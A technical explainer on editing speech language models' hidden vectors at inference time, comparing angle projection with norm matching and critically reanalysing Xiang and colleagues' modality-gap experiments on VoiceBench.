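# Changing the direction or length of hidden embeddings at inference time: angle projection and norm matching in transformer models

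## Hidden vectors, normalization and how speech enters a language model

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, represents each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) as a vector, an ordered list of often several thousand numbers. The vector changes from layer to layer, and a researcher with access to the model can overwrite it at any layer and let the run continue, with no retraining. In *Understanding the Modality Gap*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether such changes could repair wrong vectors in language models that take speech as input. They gave the vector for a spoken word either the direction or the length of the vector for the same word in writing. Changing the direction helped some models and harmed others, while changing the length nearly always harmed them.

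### The residual stream, norm and direction

A token's hidden state, or hidden embedding, is the vector that represents it at one layer. A transformer builds this vector as a running sum, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The sum starts as the embedding that the model looks up for the token. Each attention block, which moves information between tokens, then adds its output, and so does each MLP block, a small feed-forward network that works on one token at a time. Every layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output to it, so an edit to the sum persists through later layers unless one of them adds something that cancels it.

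A hidden state h = (h₁, …, h_d) has a length and a direction. The length, or norm, is the ordinary Euclidean one, ‖h‖ = √(h₁² + … + h_d²). Dividing h by its norm gives a vector u of length 1, which is the direction, so that

h = ‖h‖ · u, with u = h / ‖h‖.

The cosine of the angle between two vectors, cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), measures how similar their directions are. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

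Suppose a written word has the two-dimensional vector (3, 4) and the same word spoken has (8, 6). The norms are 5 and 10, and the directions are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The dot product is 48, so the cosine is 48/50 = 0.96 and the angle is about 16 degrees. The Euclidean distance is √29, or about 5.4. Doubling both vectors doubles the distance but leaves the cosine at 0.96, because the cosine depends only on the angle between the vectors, while the distance also depends on their lengths.

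The meaning of a direction depends on the weights applied to it. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the entire residual stream, and every weight matrix that touches it to match, would give the same model. Rotating one token's vector while leaving the weights fixed, however, does change the computation.

### What normalization does to length

In most current models a layer does not read the stream at its raw length. A normalization step first brings the vector to a standard scale. The simpler of the two common versions is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced as a cheaper substitute for LayerNorm:

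RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d).

Here ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, and g is a vector of learned gains. Since RMS(x) is ‖x‖/√d, dividing x by it produces a vector with the direction of x and a length of √d, however long x was. The gains then stretch some coordinates and shrink others.

LayerNorm is older. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, subtract the mean μ of the coordinates before dividing by their standard deviation σ, and add a learned shift b at the end:

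LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + b.

Subtracting the mean removes the component of x along the vector (1, 1, …, 1). Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and found that hidden vectors already have, on average, no component in that direction. LayerNorm and RMSNorm can therefore be treated as nearly the same for questions about length. GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia use LayerNorm, while Llama 2 and Llama 3 use RMSNorm.

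The length of the input does not affect the output of either operation. For any positive number α, RMS(αx) = α RMS(x), so α cancels between the numerator and denominator of RMSNorm. It also cancels in LayerNorm, where μ and σ both scale by α. For example, the vector (3, 4) has a root mean square of √12.5, about 3.54, so RMSNorm turns it into roughly (0.85, 1.13) before applying the gains. The vectors (6, 8) and (300, 400) give the same result.

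The one reservation concerns a small constant ε that implementations add to the denominator so that it can never be zero. Write m for the mean square of the coordinates, and put ε under the root. Then

αx / √(α²m + ε) = x / √(m + ε/α²),

which means that stretching a vector by α has exactly the effect of leaving it alone and dividing ε by α². While m is far larger than ε, nobody would notice the difference.

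Length can still matter, because normalization acts on the copy that a layer reads, and in many models the stream itself keeps its length. How much of a change in length normalization cancels depends on where it is placed, which varies between models. *LayerRoPE* (2026), a study of normalization weights in 16 pretrained models, distinguishes several placements. In the table, f stands for an attention or MLP block and x for the stream.

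| Placement | Stream after the block | Examples | Does f receive the length of x? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the block (pre-norm) | x + f(Norm(x)) | GPT-2, Llama, Qwen | No |
| Before and after the block | x + Norm(f(Norm(x))) | Gemma 2, GLM-4 | No |
| After the block, before the addition | x + Norm(f(x)) | OLMo 2 | Yes |
| After the addition | Norm(x + f(x)) | The original transformer of 2017 | Yes, though the norm then resets the stream |

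Length matters even in the first row. Doubling x doesn't change the input or output of f, but that output is added to a vector twice as long, so it counts for half as much relative to the old content.

In pre-norm designs, hidden vectors can also grow longer across layers. *Peri-LN* (2025) attributes this to the unnormalized main path, where any large value that a block adds persists into later layers. Gupta and colleagues observed this growth in their seven models, and it was steepest in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They also found that lengths varied widely between tokens at the same layer, and that normalization reduced this variation by a factor of 10 to 100.

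Xiang and colleagues compared the average speech vector with the average text vector for the same sentence and found that both the cosine and the Euclidean distance between them rise with depth. They interpret the rising distance as a growing difference in magnitude. That may be right, but the drift could also explain it. If both vectors get longer from layer to layer, the distance between them grows even when the ratio of their lengths stays fixed, as in the doubled example above. Choosing between these explanations requires the norms themselves.

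### Concepts as directions

Much work on the internals of language models assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. Under this hypothesis, a hidden state has projections of different sizes on thousands of such directions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a vector with large projections on the directions for "tallness", "pyramid" and "peak", and perhaps on one for "Matterhorn".

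The oldest evidence that a direction can represent an attribute comes from word vectors, where the step from "women" to "men" is roughly the same as the step from "queen" to "king". *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) repeats this example. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter test, following a definition by Park and colleagues. Adding a multiple of the direction to the model's vector for the context must make the attribute more probable in the output.

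Together with normalization, this leads to the common expectation that direction matters more than length. The projection of h on a concept's unit direction w is ‖h‖ cos(h, w). Stretching h multiplies its projection on every concept by the same factor without changing the proportions between concepts, and the next normalization removes that factor. Rotating h changes the proportions. Pointing a word's vector in the wrong direction should therefore make later layers process it as a different word, while lengthening it should not.

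The expectation is reasonable, but it does not follow from the hypothesis alone. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, point out that the hypothesis, as usually stated, omits magnitude, although norms vary a good deal between tokens, layers and contexts. This omission does not show that magnitude has no effect.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the linear representation hypothesis covers several distinct claims: that a concept is a constant offset between vectors, that a linear readout can recover it, or that a hidden state is a sum of feature vectors. None of these claims depends on angles or lengths. Multiplying every hidden state h by an invertible matrix A, and every readout vector w by the inverse transpose of A, leaves each readout w·h unchanged but can change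 the angles and lengths among the hidden states almost arbitrarily. An analyst who uses cosine similarity is therefore choosing a geometry that these claims don't specify.

The main example is a well-known study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues, who used the same vector in two ways. They added it to hidden states at its raw length, which affected the outcome. They also normalized it and projected it out of hidden states, an operation in which only the line it spans mattered. Both interventions worked, and the paper reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction.

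### Speech as a sequence of vectors

A language model stores an embedding for each text token but has none for sound. Traditionally, a speech recognizer transcribes the recording and the language model works from the transcript. A speech language model, as the term is used here, doesn't use a transcript and has three parts. An audio encoder turns the recording into a sequence of vectors. An adapter, which is a small network, shortens the sequence and converts each vector to the size the language model requires. The language model then processes the result as if it were a sequence of token embeddings. In Xiang and colleagues' models, the encoder comes from the speech recognizer Whisper-large-v3, the adapter has two fully connected layers and shortens the sequence fivefold, and the language model is from the Llama 3 or Qwen2.5 family.

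The encoder divides audio into equal time steps, regardless of where words begin and end. Whisper's encoder produces fifty vectors per second of sound, and about ten per second remain after the adapter. A word that takes half a second to pronounce therefore covers around five positions, while its written form may cover only one. Pauses take up positions too. Because no single speech vector represents the whole word, copying a property from the text requires first choosing a speech position for each text token. Xiang and colleagues choose the most similar one.

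They trained their models on about 1,600 hours of synthetic spoken instructions and then gave each model the same 4,947 test items twice, once as text and once as speech. The items come from VoiceBench, a benchmark for voice assistants. The modality gap is the difference between the two overall scores:

gap = score on text input − score on speech input.

Older work on multimodal models uses the same phrase to mean that vectors from two kinds of input occupy separate regions of the space. Here it always means the difference in scores.

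Full fine-tuning trains every weight of the language model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction to selected weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. In the two larger models, about 20 million of the 7 or 8 billion parameters are trainable under LoRA. The table compares the overall scores of those two models at the end of training with the score of a pipeline that combines Whisper and the unmodified language model.

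| Model | Training | Text | Speech | Gap | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full | 59.22 | 48.34 | 10.87 | 77.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 70.02 | 51.03 | 18.99 | 77.31 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Full | 53.56 | 44.49 | 9.07 | 72.39 |
| Llama3.1-8B | LoRA | 71.43 | 49.10 | 22.33 | 72.39 |

A small gap is not the same thing as a good model. In both families the LoRA version has much the wider gap, and yet it scores higher on speech as well as on text. Full fine-tuning narrows the gap here because it costs the model more on text than on speech. (In the two smaller models that Xiang and colleagues trained, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama3.2-3B, full fine-tuning did give the better speech score.)

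Across all eight trained models, speech input scored about 25 points below the original language model's score on text. About 9 of those points reflect text ability lost in training, and the other 16 are the modality gap. Xiang and colleagues tested four publicly available speech models of varied design in the same way and found gaps of 6.5 to 15.7 points. Each model, with the same weights, scored higher on written words than on spoken ones, which makes the text vectors a plausible template for repairing the speech vectors.

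## How the two edits are made

Xiang and colleagues had to find each spoken word in the recording before they could give its vectors the direction or length of those for the written word. They ran each question through the model as speech and as text, then matched the hidden states from the two runs. They then changed the speech vectors at some or all of the matched positions.

### Pairing text tokens with speech positions

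Suppose a question covers T_s positions when spoken and T_t tokens when written. At layer l, the speech run produces the vectors s₁, s₂, … and the text run produces t₁, t₂, …. Comparing each speech vector with each text vector fills a table with T_s rows and T_t columns:

A_l[i, j] = cos(sᵢ, tⱼ).

One test question was "What do they speak in Brittany?" If it takes two seconds to say, the audio takes up about 20 positions after the adapter. Comparing each position with each of the roughly eight text tokens gives about 160 cosines per layer.

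The alignment path takes the highest entry in each column. For text token j it contains the position

i*_l(j) = the i for which A_l[i, j] is largest.

Xiang and colleagues also built a second path by choosing the position at the smallest Euclidean distance.

This rule doesn't require matches to follow the order of the words. It finds each token's best match independently, so two tokens can match the same position, and a late word can match an early stretch of audio. Every token also gets a match, even one that has no sound, such as a question mark.

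The paths are still fairly orderly. Xiang and colleagues measured this with the Spearman rank correlation between a token's place in the text and the place of its match in the speech. The correlation is 1 if every later token has a later match. If five tokens match positions 2, 5, 9, 7 and 14, only the third and fourth are out of order, and the correlation is 0.9. At the end of training, the average across the models was 0.85 for the cosine path and 0.70 for the Euclidean path. The two paths had the same position for 59% of tokens. All three figures tended to rise during training, although the models were not trained directly on the matching.

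The two paths can disagree because length affects only the distance. For a text vector (0, 10), the candidate speech vector (0, 25) has a cosine of 1 but lies 15 units away, while the candidate (6, 8) has a cosine of 0.8 but lies 6.3 units away. The cosine path would choose the first candidate and the Euclidean path the second.

The cosine path is more orderly, which suggests that direction alone identifies the spoken word better than direction and length together. But the difference was small in Qwen2-Audio, a publicly available speech model that Xiang and colleagues examined separately. Its correlations were 0.79 and 0.76, and the paths agreed on 69% of tokens.

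Spearman correlation is good evidence that the model follows the sequence of words, but weaker evidence that each token is matched to the correct word. If every match came half a second late, the correlation would still be 1 because the order would be correct.

Other researchers allow only paths that cross the whole table without stepping backwards. Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, find the best such path with an algorithm called dynamic time warping. When it assigns several speech positions to one text token, they average those positions or take the middle one. They consider it reasonable to rule out backward steps because the recording and the prompt contain the same words in the same order. *Align, Integrate, and Fire* (2026) uses the same kind of path to train an adapter that shortens speech to the length of its text.

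A third option is to get the word boundaries from a separate speech recognizer. *Latent Speech-Text Transformer* (2025) does this in one variant, merging all the speech frames of a text unit into a single vector and putting silences into separate vectors. This accounts for the whole word, but it needs a second model, which can also make mistakes.

### The Alignment Path Score

Xiang and colleagues summarize the paths in one number, the Alignment Path Score (APS). It is the average similarity along the path, taken over all layers and all text tokens:

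APS = (1 / (L · T_t)) · Σ_l Σ_j A_l[i*_l(j), j],

where L is the number of layers. Suppose a model has two layers and a question has three tokens. If the best cosines are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 at the first layer and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 at the second, the score is 4.2/6 = 0.70. In the Euclidean version, distances replace the cosines, and a lower score means better alignment.

The APS uses only the speech position that best matches each token, whereas the comparison of sentence averages uses every position. In models trained with LoRA, the APS tracks the modality gap somewhat more closely than the sentence averages do. *ALAS* (Mousavi, Wang and colleagues) proposes a related score that uses correlations between audio and text representations across the layers.

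The APS averages the highest cosine in each column wherever it occurs, so a disordered path does not lower the score. A longer recording also gives each token more positions to match, which can raise the maximum by chance.

Hidden vectors also often share a large common component. *Align, Integrate, and Fire* warns that this shared mean vector can inflate raw cosines and hide differences in meaning. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions once the shared part (10, 0) is subtracted. The APS formula does not subtract this shared part, so a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% overlap between speech and text. Comparing scores between tokens, or between checkpoints of the same model, is safer than interpreting a single score on its own.

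### Choosing the positions to edit

The edits come in two versions. "Bottom3" changes the three speech positions on the path that have the lowest alignment scores. "All" changes every position on the path.

Bottom3 is meant to edit the words that the model has presumably represented worst. It always edits three tokens, though, and the test questions are often short. "Who is Sean Hannity?" has four words and perhaps six tokens, so Bottom3 would edit about half the path, compared with a tenth for a question of thirty tokens. A token with no clear counterpart in the sound, such as a question mark, may also score low and take up one of the three places.

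Even "All" leaves most speech positions unchanged. In the reasoning questions that Hsu and colleagues used, each spoken word took about 0.44 seconds, or four to five positions. The path contains one position per text token, so it includes roughly a quarter of the positions, or somewhat more where words split into several tokens. Later layers can still use the original vectors at the other positions. If the model has mistaken "Brittany" for "Britain", an edit may correct one position while neighbouring positions still represent "Britain".

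Xiang and colleagues define a cosine path and a Euclidean path but do not state which one the edits followed. The phrase "lowest alignment scores" suggests cosine, because under Euclidean distance the worst match has the highest value. They also do not explain what happens when two text tokens share a speech position and one speech vector therefore has two templates.

### The formulas

Let s be the speech vector at a selected position and t the vector of its text token. Xiang and colleagues describe the edits in words, and the formulas follow directly:

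angle projection: s → ‖s‖ · t / ‖t‖

norm matching: s → ‖t‖ · s / ‖s‖

Angle projection turns the speech vector to the direction of the text vector and keeps its length. Norm matching, which Xiang and colleagues call length normalization, keeps the speech vector's direction and rescales it to the length of the text vector.

If s = (3, 4) and t = (0, 10), their lengths are 5 and 10. The cosine of the angle between them is 40/50 = 0.8, so the angle is about 37 degrees. Angle projection gives 5 · (0, 1) = (0, 5). Norm matching gives 10 · (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8). The table compares these results with the result of doing both edits and with the results of the two operations that "projection" usually means.

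| Operation on s = (3, 4) | Result | Length | Cosine with t | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Angle projection | (0, 5) | 5 | 1 | 3.16 |
| Norm matching | (6, 8) | 10 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Both edits | (0, 10) | 10 | 1 | 6.71 |
| Orthogonal projection onto t | (0, 4) | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Removal of the component along t | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Orthogonal projection splits s into a part along t and a part at right angles to it, and keeps only the part along t, which is (0, 4). The result is shorter than s because the other part is gone. Arditi and colleagues instead removed the component along their refusal vector. Doing the same with t leaves (3, 0).

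Angle projection rotates the whole vector s within the plane that contains s and t until it points along t, and its length stays at 5. The difference from orthogonal projection grows with the angle between s and t. At a right angle, orthogonal projection onto t returns the zero vector, and at wider angles it returns a vector pointing away from t. Angle projection returns a full-length vector pointing along t in both cases. Some steering methods stop the rotation partway, but the edit of Xiang and colleagues rotates s all the way to t.

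Applying both edits, in either order, produces t itself. This is activation patching, a standard technique that replaces a hidden state in one run of a model with a hidden state from another run. For example, *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) takes a state from a run in which the model reasons step by step and inserts it into a run in which the model answers immediately. The later layers then process the inserted state in place of the original. Angle projection and norm matching split such a patch into a change of direction and a change of length.

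A hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 coordinates. One number gives its length, and the other 4,095 degrees of freedom determine its direction. Angle projection therefore replaces everything in the speech vector except its length, while norm matching replaces only the length. In a pre-norm model, the next block receives practically the same input after angle projection as after a full patch.

The edits also move the vector by different distances. For an angle θ between s and t, the distances are

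angle projection: 2‖s‖ sin(θ/2)

norm matching: | ‖t‖ − ‖s‖ |

Angle projection can move s by at most twice its length. Norm matching has no upper limit, since t may be many times longer than s. In the example, norm matching moves the vector further, but it would hardly move s if the two vectors were nearly equal in length. If one edit harms a model more than the other, the size of the change may therefore be a cause, as well as its kind. Xiang and colleagues did not equalize the two distances.

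### The need for a transcript

Both edits require t, which comes from running the same question as text, so they need a correct transcript. They also need an unedited speech run to find the path before the edited run.

A voice assistant has only the recording. If it got a transcript from a speech recognizer, it could run the pipeline instead. Xiang and colleagues therefore describe their edits as analytical probes applied after training, and suggest building the same idea into training.

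The procedure tests whether the model would answer better if the vectors at certain speech positions had the direction or length of the text vectors. An improvement shows that the replaced property affected the answer, but not that the model's only error was misrecognizing the word at that position. Beyond the first layers, a text vector also contains information from earlier tokens, collected by attention. The vector for "Brittany" may represent much of the question, including that it is about a language, and angle projection copies that context along with the word. Hsu and colleagues express a similar reservation about their own alignment, which pairs positions without assuming that deep hidden states contain only local information.

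### The unnamed layer

Xiang and colleagues do not say at which layer they make the edits, in the main text or the appendices. They describe modifying "speech token embeddings", but they use "embedding" for vectors at any layer. The phrase could mean the vectors that enter the language model, the hidden states at one chosen layer, or those at every layer in turn. The APS can't be used to tell which they mean, because it averages over all layers, and the path can differ from one layer to the next.

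These readings describe different experiments. At the input, t is a token's embedding, which is the same in every sentence, and the model can still build on the edited vector in all its layers. At a middle layer, t already includes context. If the edit is repeated at every layer, the selected positions follow the text run's direction through the whole model, and each edit discards the direction the speech run would have given them.

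An edit made only after the last attention block cannot change the answer, because no later block moves information from the question to the position where the model generates the answer. The edits changed accuracy, so at least some of them must have been made earlier.

The effect of an edit can depend strongly on the layer where it is made. In an exploratory test on the speech model Qwen2.5-Omni, Hsu and colleagues adjusted the speech hidden states to have the same means and standard deviations as the text states. Accuracy on a set of reasoning questions fell from 62.3% to 46.8% when they did this at the input layer, but only to 61.2% at the last layer. Their adjustment differs from both edits of Xiang and colleagues because it can change direction and length together.

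Patching studies of audio models also found large differences between layers. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of how these models use tone of voice, found that replacing the hidden state at the answer position had almost no effect at layer 1, unlike the main patch at layer 25 or 26. Replacing the states at all positions could also change the output, but sometimes in the opposite direction. *Why Can't They Remember?* (2026) patched the last token in models that had failed to recall sounds from earlier in a conversation. The patch improved results by at most 7 percentage points when applied eight layers below the layer where a simple classifier read the information best.

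Early edits may still be harmful despite the results of these two studies. Both patched the end of the prompt, where the relevant information arrives only after attention has collected it from earlier positions. Xiang and colleagues edited the positions of the question's words, which later tokens can attend to from the first attention block onwards. An early edit there can spread through more layers, which fits the large loss Hsu and colleagues saw at the input.

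How much norm matching changes a vector's length also depends on the layer. Hsu and colleagues measured the typical lengths of speech and text vectors at each block of Qwen2-Audio, before normalization. The speech vectors were between 0.75 and 45 times as long as the text vectors, depending on the block. Norm matching would lengthen a typical speech vector by a third at the lowest ratio and shrink it to about 1/45 of its length at the highest. Xiang and colleagues edited Qwen2-Audio, among other models, but we can't tell how much their norm edit changed its vectors without knowing which layer they edited.

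## What the edits did in five speech language models

Xiang and colleagues tested both edits on four of the eight models they had trained and on Qwen2-Audio, a public model from another team. They ran each edit in its Bottom3 and All versions, for ten results per edit. Angle projection raised the score in six of its ten results, and norm matching did so in one. The largest gain was about five percentage points on a set of 553 questions, and the smaller changes could be due to chance.

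### The models and the test questions

Xiang and colleagues made the eight models by training four language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.2-3B and Llama3.1-8B, once in full and once with LoRA, on the same 637,283 spoken requests with written replies. They had a larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrite the text to sound like conversation, and filtered it for safety, clarity and naturalness. They then generated the audio with the speech synthesizer CosyVoice, transcribed every recording with Whisper, and discarded recordings whose transcripts had more than one word in ten wrong. The remaining requests last about nine seconds on average.

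Xiang and colleagues trained each model on the data twice, which took about a day on 16 A100 GPUs, and scored it at five checkpoints, 2,000 training steps apart. They edited only the final versions of the two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. Qwen2-Audio was trained differently, with a large pre-training stage on audio tasks and a last stage on preferred answers.

All the editing tests used sd-qa, one of the five VoiceBench subsets in the evaluation. Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026) describe it in *VoiceBench* as 553 short factual questions read by people with various accents. The questions average seven words and 4.7 seconds. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of three leading 2024 models could answer from memory.

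The trained models had therefore learned from synthetic voices but were tested on human ones, which may account for part of their trouble with speech. Chen and colleagues gave six voice assistants another set of questions in both synthetic and human voices, and all six scored higher on the synthetic recordings.

### Similarity and the modality gap

Before editing anything, Xiang and colleagues checked whether models with more similar speech and text vectors also had smaller modality gaps. They averaged each checkpoint's similarity over all layers and fitted a straight line relating that average to the gap. The table lists R², the share of the variation in the gap that the line accounts for.

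| Measure | LoRA, sentence averages | LoRA, path score | Full, sentence averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, all models | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Distance, Qwen models | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Distance, Llama models | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

The relation was strong under LoRA and much weaker under full fine-tuning, where the path score did no better than the sentence averages. Xiang and colleagues suggest that LoRA leaves the original text representations intact, while full fine-tuning allows the model to overfit.

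The narrower range of gaps under full fine-tuning may be a simpler explanation for the lower R². The gaps ran from 9.1 to 22.6 points, compared with 15.6 to 53.2 under LoRA. When the range is narrow, the same scatter around a line makes up a larger share of the variation, which lowers R².

The data points are also not independent, since each model contributes five from successive stages of training. Similarity rose and the gap fell as training went on, so anything else that changed steadily over those steps would correlate with the gap too. Some of the narrowing came from falling text scores. In Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA, the gap fell by 21.9 points between the first and last checkpoints because the speech score rose by 16.9 points and the text score dropped by 5.

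In the two smaller LoRA models, about 60% of the narrowing came from AdvBench, the part of VoiceBench that contains harmful requests. Its score is the share of replies with a stock refusal such as "Sorry, I cannot". Llama3.2-3B with LoRA refused 11% of the spoken requests at the first checkpoint and 80% at the last. Over the same period, its score on spoken factual questions rose from 20% to 40%, but its scores on spoken multiple-choice questions stayed near or below the 25% expected from guessing. The overall gap combines these abilities, so a correlation with that gap doesn't show which abilities depend on alignment.

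Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation does not establish a cause, and give this as their reason for editing the vectors.

### What the rising distance means

The distance between the average speech and text vectors grows with depth, which Xiang and colleagues interpret as a growing difference in magnitude.

The distance alone can't establish that. For a speech vector s and a text vector t at an angle θ,

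‖s − t‖² = (‖s‖ − ‖t‖)² + 2‖s‖‖t‖(1 − cos θ).

Only the term (‖s‖ − ‖t‖)² measures a difference in length, and is zero when the lengths are equal. The other term measures the difference in direction multiplied by both lengths, so it can grow even while the angle shrinks if both vectors get longer.

Suppose that s and t both have length 10 at an early layer, with a cosine of 0.5. The distance between them is √(2 · 100 · 0.5) = 10. At a later layer, both have length 40 and the cosine is 0.8, so the distance is √(2 · 1600 · 0.2), or about 25.3. The vectors are now about two and a half times as far apart, even though they are more similar in direction and still equal in length to each other.

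Growth on this scale is common. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026), a study of hidden states, reports that the length of the residual stream grew by a factor of 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base, 4.3 in GPT-2 small and 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B over the layers it analysed. *LayerRoPE* reports growth of several orders of magnitude between the input embeddings and the final layers in many models.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives an argument for why this happens. It treats each layer's output as an independent random vector of length 1. The sum over L layers then has an expected squared length of L, so the stream is about √L long. To have much influence on a stream of that length, the next layer must add a vector of similar length, which makes the stream longer still.

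If a speech embedding and a text embedding both have length r, the distance between them is r√(2(1 − cos θ)), where θ is the angle between them. If r grows by a factor of 4.4, 1 − cos θ has to shrink by a factor of 4.4², or about 19.4, to keep the distance constant. A cosine that started at 0.5 would have to reach 0.97. We would therefore expect the distance to rise as embeddings get longer, whether or not speech and text differ in length.

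When vectors are averaged over a sentence, the length of the average also depends on how closely their directions agree. Two vectors of length 10 have an average of length 10 if they point the same way, but about 7.1 if they are at right angles. Speech covers more positions than text and includes pauses, so the speech and text averages could differ in length even if the individual vectors did not.

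Measurements by Hsu and colleagues in Qwen2-Audio are separate evidence that speech and text vectors differ in length. Xiang and colleagues give no such measurements for the models they trained, but their editing results are indirect evidence of a difference. Norm matching changed those models' scores by up to 7.8 points, which would be very unlikely if the speech vectors had already been about as long as their text counterparts.

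### Scores after editing

The table shows the percentage of sd-qa questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | Speech, no edit | Angle, Bottom3 | Angle, All | Norm, Bottom3 | Norm, All | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 33.45 | 38.52 | 38.70 | 37.25 | 32.73 | 43.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 38.88 | 40.51 | 38.88 | 38.16 | 31.10 | 47.92 |
| Llama3.1-8B, full | 36.53 | 32.91 | 34.00 | 31.65 | 30.74 | 41.05 |
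| Llama3.1-8B, LoRA | 45.75 | 49.19 | 47.74 | 42.86 | 39.96 | 53.16 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 35.08 | 35.99 | 34.18 | 33.27 | 34.72 | 58.77 |

The next table gives the change, in percentage points, from the unedited speech score. The figure in brackets is the share of the model's sd-qa gap that the edit closed, and it is negative where the edit widened the gap.

| Model | Gap on sd-qa | Angle, Bottom3 | Angle, All | Norm, Bottom3 | Norm, All |
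|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 10.13 | +5.07 (50%) | +5.25 (52%) | +3.80 (38%) | −0.72 (−7%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 9.04 | +1.63 (18%) | 0 (0%) | −0.72 (−8%) | −7.78 (−86%) |
| Llama3.1-8B, full | 4.52 | −3.62 (−80%) | −2.53 (−56%) | −4.88 (−108%) | −5.79 (−128%) |
| Llama3.1-8B, LoRA | 7.41 | +3.44 (46%) | +1.99 (27%) | −2.89 (−39%) | −5.79 (−78%) |
| Qwen2-Audio | 23.69 | +0.91 (4%) | −0.90 (−4%) | −1.81 (−8%) | −0.36 (−2%) |

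Angle projection raised the score in six of the ten settings, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in three. Norm matching raised it in one and lowered it in nine. Angle projection scored higher than norm matching in nine settings, including both tests of the fully tuned Llama model, where both edits lowered the score but norm matching lowered it more. The evidence that turning the vectors works better than rescaling them is therefore more consistent than the evidence that turning them works better than leaving them alone.

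Xiang and colleagues report improvements of 7.52% for Llama3.1-8B and 4.19% for Qwen2.5-7B, both with LoRA and Bottom3. These are relative figures. Llama's score rose from 45.75 to 49.19, a gain of 3.44 percentage points, or 7.52% of 45.75. Qwen's rose by 1.63 points. The fully tuned Qwen model gained the most, 5.25 points, or 15.7% in relative terms.

They also write that angle projection consistently improved the LoRA models, but one of the four results was a tie. Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.88 both without an edit and with every position on the path edited.

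Editing more positions didn't reliably help. With angle projection, All did worse than Bottom3 in three models and better in the two fully tuned ones, by one question in Qwen and six in Llama. With norm matching, All did more harm than Bottom3 in every model except Qwen2-Audio. An average-length question covers about 47 speech positions in the trained models, so Bottom3 changes only about 6% of them, but it still moved scores by as much as five points.

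The gap on sd-qa is a small part of the overall modality gap. In Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA, the gap is 9 points on sd-qa but about 30 on each of the two multiple-choice sets. The overall score is the unweighted average of five sets, so if the other four stayed the same, the 1.63-point gain on sd-qa would narrow the overall gap of 18.99 points by 0.33. For Llama3.1-8B with LoRA, the overall gap of 22.33 points would narrow by 0.69.

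This also weakens the link between the edits and the correlations that motivated them. The correlations concern the overall gap, and most of that gap comes from tasks on which Xiang and colleagues did not try the edits. In one of those tasks, the larger multiple-choice set, questions average 53 words and 24 seconds of audio, so three edited positions would be a much smaller part of each question.

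### Four edited answers

Xiang and colleagues print the answers to four questions that a model got right as text but wrong as speech. The table summarizes its answers to the spoken versions.

| Question | No edit | Angle, Bottom3 | Angle, All | Norm, Bottom3 | Norm, All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do they speak in Brittany? | English, in Britain | Breton (right) | French, with some Breton (marked right) | Scottish Gaelic, Welsh, Cornish and others | Cockney |
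| Who is Sean Hannity? | An American actor and comedian | A conservative commentator (right) | A conservative commentator (right) | A British comedian | A conservative commentator (right) |
| What's the biggest wasp? | The tarantula hawk | The Asian giant hornet (right) | The golden paper wasp | The Great Barrier Reef | The Great Barrier Reef |
| Where does *American Horror Story: Murder House* take place? | A fictional town modelled on New Orleans | Los Angeles (right) | New York City | Los Angeles (right) | New York City |

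The Brittany question is the clearest case of a misheard word. Without an edit, the model answered as if asked about Britain. With angle projection at three positions, it answered about Breton and the region where people speak it. With norm matching, it still answered about Britain, but its answers moved from English to other languages of the British Isles and then to a London accent. The two edits should differ in this way if direction determines which word a vector represents.

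The model's original answer to the wasp question, the tarantula hawk, was on topic because it is a large wasp. Xiang and colleagues class the answer as a factual error, and angle projection at three positions corrected it. Applying angle projection at every position on the path produced a different wrong wasp. Both versions of norm matching produced an answer about the Great Barrier Reef, described as so big that "it can even be seen from space", which kept the idea of great size but was no longer about wasps. An error of that kind is surprising if normalization removes length before each block processes the stream.

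The result on the last question is harder to explain, because the two Bottom3 edits produced the same correct answer word for word, although one changes only direction and the other only length. Since the length edit also worked, the text direction is unlikely to be the reason for the correction. The model may have been nearly undecided between several cities, so that almost any disturbance at those positions would have changed its choice.

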